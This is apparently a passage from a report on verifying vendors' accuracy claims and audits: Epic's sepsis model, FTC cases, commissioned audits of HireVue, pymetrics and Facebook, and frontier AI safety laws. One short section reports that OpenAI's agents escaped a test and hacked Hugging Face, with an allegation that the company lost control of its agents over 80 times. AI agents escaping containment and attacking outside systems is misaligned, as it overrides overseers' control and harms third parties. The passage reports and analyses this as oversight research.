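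Epic had trained its program to predict which patients hospitals billed for sepsis, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The program's inputs also included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a high score after the order.

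A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the program's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its predictions were made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the program ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from every stage of a hospital stay. A hospital could have matched or beaten Epic's figure by including predictions that came too late to help patients.

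Epic developed and validated the program on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Even a sample that large is little evidence of how the program would perform at a fourth health system several years later.

Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But hospitals needed to know whether the program would alert staff to patients they had not already noticed, and Epic's figure did not show that.

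Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the usual tuning. It argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's argument that the program would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

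A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the program already missed two thirds of cases and would then have missed at least that many. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the program ranks patients regardless of threshold. The 183 patients matter, but the program alerted on 38 stays for each of them, and staff who receive that many alerts may start to ignore them.

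Epic's best evidence came from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland that validated the program on its own patients before running a randomised trial in its emergency department. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that patients whose records displayed the warning received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. MetroHealth had also organised pharmacists and doctors to respond to the warnings, so the trial tested the program and the response together. A mediocre predictor can evidently be useful in a hospital that plans its response carefully, but most buyers could not assume they would get the same result.

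### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. The company began recommending that hospitals train the program on their own data before use, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Both changes addressed criticisms that outside researchers had made.

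Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. A hospital that believed Epic the second time would have been right about this figure, but before the study it had little independent evidence for it.

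Hospitals still could not use the program without adjusting it first. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At Michigan, catching 60% meant catching about 25 of 41 cases per 1,000 encounters, with about 160 false alarms. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to 42%. All four health systems had tuned the program beforehand, so the study does not show how it performs without tuning.

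Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first used the usual method, which takes the highest score from each stay or, for patients with sepsis, the highest from the eight hours before it began. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Both sets of figures describe the same program and patients, and a vendor could honestly advertise either. Tuttle and colleagues think the hourly method is closer to what clinicians experience, but accept that its result depends on the time window researchers choose.

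Some customers kept using the original version even after independent tests. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Rite Aid, Evolv, Workado and Pieces

American enforcement agencies have pursued both vendors that made doubtful claims and a buyer that made no attempt to check. All four companies settled, so no court has tested most of the allegations below.

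| Product | What the vendor claimed | What others measured |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | AUC of 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan |
| Epic Sepsis Model, second version | AUC of 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |
| Workado's AI detector | 98% accuracy | 53% on general text |
| Evolv's weapons scanner | Detects all weapons | No overall rate, but it missed a seven-inch knife |
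| Pieces' clinical summaries | Under 1 severe error per 100,000 | No published rate |
| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Vendors disclaimed accuracy | Thousands of false matches, rate unknown |

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC alleged that the company did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. According to the FTC, Rite Aid also ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring the rate of false matches, expanded the system anyway, and later switched to a second vendor without asking for test results.

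The errors would have been easy to find. Over five days, a single photograph set off more than 900 alerts at over 130 Rite Aid stores across the country. Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one false match. In December 2023, the FTC proposed a settlement that would ban Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and require proof of accuracy before it used any similar system.

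Evolv sold scanners to more than 800 schools, often under contracts lasting several years. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing at a school. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A school that had tried both settings with a bag of knives, laptops and water bottles would have discovered before signing that detecting more knives meant more false alarms. Under the settlement proposed in November 2024, some schools could cancel their contracts.

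Workado advertised a program to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the company claimed 98% accuracy, but that independent testing found 53% on general text. According to the complaint, Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, so a buyer checking blog posts was relying on a figure for a different kind of text. The final order forbids accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires Workado to keep that evidence, according to the FTC.

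The case against Pieces Technologies is less clear. Pieces sold software that summarises patients' records, and claimed that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contained a "severe hallucination", meaning a seriously false or misleading statement. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general called its figures "likely inaccurate", but published no rate of his own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures.

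Pieces' method gives a buyer reason to doubt its accuracy claims. The company told Healthcare Dive that it selected summaries at random, had a second AI program flag any that might contain a severe error, and sent those to a physician. If the second program missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be about twice the reported one. By the rule of three, physicians would have to read 300,000 summaries themselves and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough to review, but having physicians read that many would have been very expensive.

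The settlement with Texas carried no financial penalty, but it requires Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises, and to warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. Buyers could ask every vendor for the same information, even when no settlement requires it.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

The most useful step a buyer can take is to test the program on its own cases before committing to the purchase. The Boston hospitals ran Epic's program without showing its scores to staff. This protects patients from bad alerts and prevents the alerts from influencing the diagnoses that researchers later use to judge them. The buyer should choose the cases and keep them from the vendor until the test, or the vendor could tune the program to them. An audit the vendor offers as proof of accuracy or fairness does not replace such a test.

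Before the trial, the buyer and vendor should agree on what counts as passing. A hospital might require the program to catch 60% of sepsis cases before staff act, with no more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 stays. It needs both requirements because a vendor can meet either one alone by changing the alert threshold.

The contract can also give the buyer the right to keep testing after each update and to publish the results. Vendors reasonably worry that a customer will configure a product badly and then publish a damning report, which is roughly what Epic said had happened at Michigan. Letting the vendor see the results and reply before publication would address much of this concern, but if the vendor could block publication, other buyers would have only the vendor's own figures.

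Contracts should require vendors to disclose known faults before the sale and new ones as they find them. Disclosure protects the public only if the buyer acts on what it learns, as the Post Office's purchase of Horizon shows.

A warranty can then tie payment to measured performance, with a refund if the program falls below the agreed level. Unlike a penalty for fraud, the refund is due even when the vendor sincerely believed its figure, so the vendor has a reason to check it. Vendors can fairly object that results depend partly on the customer. Rite Aid, for example, filled its database with blurry photographs after its vendor had warned that good ones were essential. A workable warranty would therefore specify the conditions of use as well as the required results.

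In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. An agency without access to the code or data may query the system and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The second option is weaker because the vendor runs the test. In a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, the office told agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one vendor.

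### What small buyers cannot afford

A large university hospital can do all this, but a small one may not have enough patients. If 3.3% of stays involve sepsis, as at the Boston hospitals, 1,000 stays include only 33 cases. If the program caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 370 cases, or 11,000 stays. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year would need more than five years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the program by then. The hospital would also need statisticians, and doctors with time to review records. A small buyer also has little power to demand a refund clause from a vendor whose software already runs the rest of the hospital.

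Ten such hospitals could collect the same number of cases in about seven months. They could share the cost of one test team and negotiate one set of contract terms. The four health systems in the 2026 study pooled their results without sharing any patient data, so privacy need not prevent this. Joint funding would also make each hospital less likely to wait for another to pay for the test.

A pooled average over ten hospitals can hide one where the program works badly. Thresholds in the 2026 study were as far apart as 14 and 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. A small hospital would still need a short silent trial of its own. A few weeks would be enough to count the daily alerts its staff would receive, though it might have to rely on the shared study for how many cases the program would miss.

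## Audits that the developer commissions

A small hospital or benefits agency that cannot run its own tests may ask the vendor for an outside audit. Under the *auditee-pays model*, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the auditor is competent and every sentence of the report is true, the audit can still mislead the buyer, because the vendor has influenced what the auditor examined and how much of the result others will read.

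### How a true report can mislead

Suppose the vendor of the fraud detector sells one version for housing benefit and another for disability benefit, and hires an auditor. The vendor can shape the outcome at several points:

| What the vendor decides | True statement in the report | What a buyer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The detector flags men and women at the same rate | It flags the right people |
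| The product | The housing version was right on 97% of claims | So is the disability version |
| The data | It did well on 2,000 complete claims | It copes with the incomplete claims agencies receive |
| The final wording | There are "opportunities for improvement" | There is nothing seriously wrong |
| Publication | An outside firm approved the detector | No outside firm rejected it |

The choice of what to test may matter most. A detector that picked claimants at random would flag men and women at the same rate, so it could pass this fairness audit while being useless.

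An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope and soften the wording of the report, even if the developer never asks. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedents of companies compromising their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them. Assigning auditors at random would weaken the incentive to please the developer.

Control over publication can do a lot of damage by itself. Suppose reliable detectors always pass an audit and unreliable ones pass 20% of the time. If the agency starts out 80% confident that a detector is reliable and the vendor commissioned only one audit, a pass should raise that confidence to about 95%. But if the vendor commissions five independent audits, an unreliable detector has a 67% chance of passing at least one. If the vendor would have withheld any failures, the same published pass should raise the agency's confidence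 only to about 86%.

The agency will rarely know which case it is in because, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined work when companies demanded to review the audit before its public release. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said that companies' lawyers often turn the firm down because an audit might find a problem the company can't fix, and the company could then no longer plead ignorance. The public therefore probably sees audits mostly from companies that expected to do well.

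### HireVue's audit by ORCAA

HireVue sells software for interviewing and scoring job applicants. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the FTC about the company's use of AI, which included analysing applicants' faces. The following year, HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's algorithm auditing firm. O'Neil had written *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on the harm algorithms can do, so ORCAA's approval was valuable to HireVue.

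ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports that in April and May of that year the firm examined one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, screening students and other people early in their careers. Applicants answered questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication. The employer interviewed those with the highest scores, rejected those with the lowest, and had a person review the rest. ORCAA did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict results such as sales or job tenure.

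ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its customers, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked each how the software could fail and what that would mean for them, then arranged their concerns in a grid and discussed with HireVue which were most serious. ORCAA also reviewed documents about how HireVue built and tested its models. The Markup reported that ORCAA did not look at the software's code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people.

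The main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue already tested for bias with the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American employment regulators. Under this rule, a selection method raises concern if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the women's rate is 93% of the men's and the method is acceptable. HireVue's policy was to withhold any assessment that showed a large and statistically significant gap by race, ethnicity, gender or age.

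ORCAA also concluded that the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It did not examine whether people with high scores turned out to be better employees. A program that copies people's judgements can copy their mistakes, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

The audit found that the share of videos HireVue set aside for human review differed between ethnic groups. The company set aside about 5% of all videos because they seemed to contain too little for the software to score, and minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals to human review. But this doesn't show that minority candidates benefited, because a person might not have penalized a short answer that the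 algorithm marks down, and the lowest scores led to rejection.

ORCAA listed 20 steps to address the concerns people had raised. HireVue had started or finished six before the audit and reported completing four since, while the other ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA noted that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about these steps and about data security without checking them.

### How HireVue described the audit

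HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release that quoted the "work as advertised" finding. The company correctly stated that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this a "representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case.

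Both descriptions could be true. In *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's blog, Zuloaga (2021) called the case a representative *pre-built* assessment, and a case can be typical of the company's ready-made products without being typical of its business. But a personnel manager who read only the press release would not have learned of ORCAA's qualification, or that the auditors had taken the company's word for the fixes.

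Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit and caring more about good press than about examining itself, according to VentureBeat. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before seeing the report. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing material undermined the whole field.

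HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had released the report and specified the scenario in its press release. Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most HireVue candidates experience. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had misrepresented the results. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that the dispute reflected a lack of legal standards for such audits.

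HireVue's defence is reasonable on scope and access, but weaker on the word "representative", which the company kept using after its auditor had cautioned against it. HireVue should also have included the words that followed "work as advertised", because it advertised that its software could identify good candidates, and ORCAA had not tested that.

### What pymetrics let its auditors do

In the summer of 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited a competitor, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 games, and its software looked for those who played like the employer's best staff. pymetrics claimed that every model it deployed satisfied the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the terms they set before testing this claim:

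- pymetrics paid the university through a grant, and all the money arrived before the researchers delivered their findings.
- The researchers did not tell the company which tests they would run.
- pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the researchers discussed it publicly, but they had the final say over what they wrote.
- The company's confidentiality rights covered only its code, data and internal manuals. The researchers put the contract and budget online.

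pymetrics gave them the source code, records of seven completed projects, and the full data from one of those projects. They read the code and confirmed that it calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. Then they played the part of an employer trying to obtain a biased model, feeding in manipulated data about its current staff. The software either corrected the bias or refused to approve the model.

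The researchers found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from deploying a model without the bias check. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers judged reasonable.

The researchers also noticed that some groups skipped more games than others. pymetrics filled in missing results with the median for all players, which might have hidden differences between groups. They tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

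The pymetrics audit is much better evidence than an auditor's summary of what the company's staff believe, but it supports only a narrow claim. The researchers had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether pymetrics' games measured anything relevant to a job, so an employer could not infer from the audit that pymetrics picked good staff.

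Pymetrics also kept some control over the evidence. It drew the random sample of five recent projects itself, and the researchers assumed that it had acted in good faith. They did watch a live demonstration to check that the code matched what the company used. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper. Wilson and colleagues say the four helped with the background and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

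### The Facebook privacy assessments

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits. Facebook had to get one every two years under a settlement with the FTC, reached in 2011 and finalized in 2012, after the agency accused it of deceiving users about privacy. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the audits.

PwC's report on the two years to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump, had harvested users' personal data. EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report through a freedom of information request, puts the number of users affected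 at 87 million.

At the end of its conclusion, PwC noted that it had judged the controls against the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning Facebook's own description of what it did. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined this programme. PwC tested whether the controls operated as described, so all 61 could pass even if none was designed to catch an app developer passing data to a consultancy.

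In June 2015 the FTC asked for details of how PwC's previous assessment had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", which forwarded it to the FTC. PwC explained that it had left out companies that still operated independently, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself. It had tested Facebook's controls where those companies used them, and it offered to speak to the FTC directly. When the FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017, PwC again sent its written answer through Facebook, saying that the company's description of its process was consistent with the controls in PwC's report.

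Other companies under FTC orders have had similar assessments. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls them less rigorous than audits because they compare a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard. It cites Chris Hoofnagle's research on Google. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company in several privacy cases during the same period.

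Facebook agreed to stricter terms in July 2019, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put them into effect the following April. The assessor may no longer base any finding "primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management, and must identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, and the assessor must give its working documents to the FTC on request, without claiming confidentiality. The order also specifies what the privacy programme must contain, so Facebook can no longer set the whole standard itself, and it extends the programme to WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014.

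Facebook still selects the assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice, and the company cannot remove the assessor without a majority vote of a board committee of independent directors. The word "primarily" lets the assessor rely partly on management, which is probably unavoidable in a company that size.

The first assessment under the new order was much less favourable. It found "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, although it also recognised Facebook's commitment to rebuilding the programme. In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused the company of violating the order. The stricter rules may explain the change, but so may the switch to a different firm, Protiviti, or the fact that the assessment covered only the first 180 days of a new programme. The public could not judge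 the findings because the explanation of the shortfalls was blacked out in the version MLex obtained.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to enforce a law requiring independent audits of commercial hiring software. The law, Local Law 144, applies to employers, not to the vendors that build the software. An employer must have an auditor examine a covered tool every year and must post the results on its website.

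The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each race and gender, and each combination of the two, then divides every rate by the highest one. If a tool passes 60% of white men and 42% of Black women, and no group does better than white men, the ratio for Black women is 0.7. That would fall short of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the 0.7 ratio and keep using the tool, although it might have to defend itself under federal discrimination law.

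The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, explains that two employers could use the same product and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is covered. Vendors had lobbied for a narrow definition. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

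Researchers found very few audits. *Auditing Work* counted 19 around the time the law took effect, five of them from vendors that the law did not bind. For a larger study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such software and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law or that paid for an audit and didn't post it.

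The city's enforcement did little to settle the question. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaints line, and three quarters did not reach the right department.

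Existing audits depend heavily on data from the companies concerned. In *Auditing Work*, auditors described vendors' reluctance to release data as one of the biggest obstacles. One auditor said that the city's guidance was so loose that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". Another had a client that had no records of applicants' gender and assumed that half were women. If a client assigned genders at random, the ratio would be close to 1 however biased the tool was.

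Several employers may share one audit as long as it includes their data, and vendors such as HireVue have begun commissioning these audits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. This saves money, and a vendor is better placed than its customers to fix a fault. But a law meant to check employers can then depend on an audit that the developer arranged.

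### The European Union's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act fixes several of these weaknesses. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. The European Commission decides which platforms the rule covers, so a platform can't declare itself exempt. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.

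The Act also bars audit fees that depend on the result. A firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and it cannot have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the platform still picks the firm and can drop it after a harsh report.

The standard is harder to fix because the Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children, and reasonable people disagree about how much reduction is enough. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who adopted those benchmarks without questioning them would repeat PwC's approach at Facebook, but rejecting them would mean devising a better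 standard and defending it to the client.

### What even a weak audit achieves

ORCAA never examined HireVue's code, but its audit led the company to discover that it was referring minority candidates for human review at a different rate from other candidates. Even a limited audit can prompt a developer to look for faults and make it more likely to find them, which helps when the developer is honest but unaware of them.

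Auditors working under Local Law 144 described similar effects in *Auditing Work*. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data and ending in acceptance. Some clients that had shared little data gave full access once the first results showed a problem. These accounts come from people who sell audits, and they don't establish that any applicant was treated more fairly.

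Publishing an audit report also helps outsiders hold a company accountable. Critics could challenge HireVue's use of "representative" because they had ORCAA's wording to compare it with. Some New York auditors expected published ratios to help people sue over discrimination, though another thought almost no applicant could meet the burden of proof.

Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, considered HireVue a pioneer whose example others should follow, and pointed out that human recruiters are often arbitrary too. That is a fair argument for a limited audit over none. But the German Marshall Fund warns of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim credit it hasn't earned. A weak audit's value to a buyer depends on what the buyer would have done without it. An agency that would have relied on the vendor's brochure loses little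 by also reading an audit, but one that cancels its own trial because the vendor has an audit may end up with less evidence.

Even a tough audit may change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its effect on civil rights. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the audit. In their final report, published in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nobody outside the company had the power to make it adopt the rest.

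## Safety reports and conformity declarations by AI developers

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, write most of the published evidence about its safety themselves. This gives outsiders less of a role than a commissioned audit, in which they at least write the conclusion. American states have begun to require such safety documents by law, and the European Union will let the developers of most high-risk AI systems declare that their own products comply with its rules.

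### What frontier developers publish

A *safety framework* is a company's policy on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. It usually lists which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, what safeguards it will add at each level of capability, and who decides whether to release a model. With a new model, the company usually publishes a *system card*, or *model card*, with its test results. Some companies also publish *risk reports*, in which they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable.

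*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that executives usually have the final say. At OpenAI, staff report test results to an internal advisory group, which makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and may do so without the group, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. Under the Anthropic framework the paper examined, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided, then informed the board and a separate trust. These arrangements may stop a careless release, but everyone involved relies mainly on reports by the company's own staff.

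Outsiders can reproduce only some of the results in a system card. Anyone with ordinary access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it and compare the score with the company's. They can't repeat tests that used secret questions or a version of the model without safeguards, or test a model that the company uses only internally. Companies may hire outside evaluators for such work, but in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, none of the 12 companies promised to let evaluators write their reports without interference.

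### What the law asks for and who checks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, even for models they use only internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and, as Fortune (2026) noted, forbids misleading statements about compliance. It excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so this rule may not penalize a developer that sincerely missed a danger.

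The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no official has to check a framework or a model before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules on key definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

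In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI announced it.

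In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had misled the public. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports public nuisance and unfair competition claims but mentions none under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

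New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to test the models, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, under which it must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The AI Office may demand further documents. It may also obtain independent evidence by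 testing a model itself, but it does not have to do so before the model goes on sale.

The Act treats a different group of AI systems as high-risk because of how they are used, for example in hiring, policing or deciding who receives public benefits. Most developers of these systems will follow a procedure called internal control. The vendor of our benefits agency's fraud detector would check its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity, and put the CE mark on the product. No outside body would examine the detector first, though national authorities could ask for the documents later. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and products such as medical devices follow their own sector's rules, which often require one.

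These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

| Law | What the developer produces | Who may check it | Applies from |
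|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports | Attorney general and a new state office | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Tests, risk assessments, incident reports | AI Office | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| EU AI Act, internal control | Declaration of conformity | National authorities | December 2027 |

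### Declaring conformity without a standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough and to allow human oversight, but leaves the details to technical standards. The European bodies responsible for those standards missed their August 2025 deadline, which was a main reason for the postponement. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that developers are meanwhile deciding for themselves what the law requires.

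Its example is a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud when no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. If the vendor decides that wrongly flagging 5% of honest claims is acceptable, it can write that figure into its documents, test the detector against it and declare conformity. If fraud is rare, most of the claims the detector flags could be honest. If a claimant sues, the court may have no other standard to consult, and later vendors may copy the 5% figure.

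The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for risk and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Just Security argues that a published limit on errors would have forced an earlier correction. That may be too hopeful, since the authority would still have had to measure its errors and act on them, but outsiders could at least have asked for the error rate and compared it with the limit.

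American employment law is a better comparison. Congress banned discrimination in hiring without specifying how to measure it, and in 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines that include a measure, the four-fifths rule. The rule is crude, and its drafters had paper tests in mind, but it let researchers auditing pymetrics check the company's software against a threshold the company had not chosen.

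Developers benefit only partly from the lack of standards, because they must spend money on compliance without knowing whether a court will accept their interpretation of the requirements, and the eventual standard may contradict it. The postponement gives the standards bodies more time, but Just Security attributes part of the delay to problems that time alone won't solve: few people understand both the engineering and the law, and companies on the committees have reasons to keep the standards loose.

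### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on risks and safeguards, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

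Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion.

| Subject | Median score | Score with every best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits on risk and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
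| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

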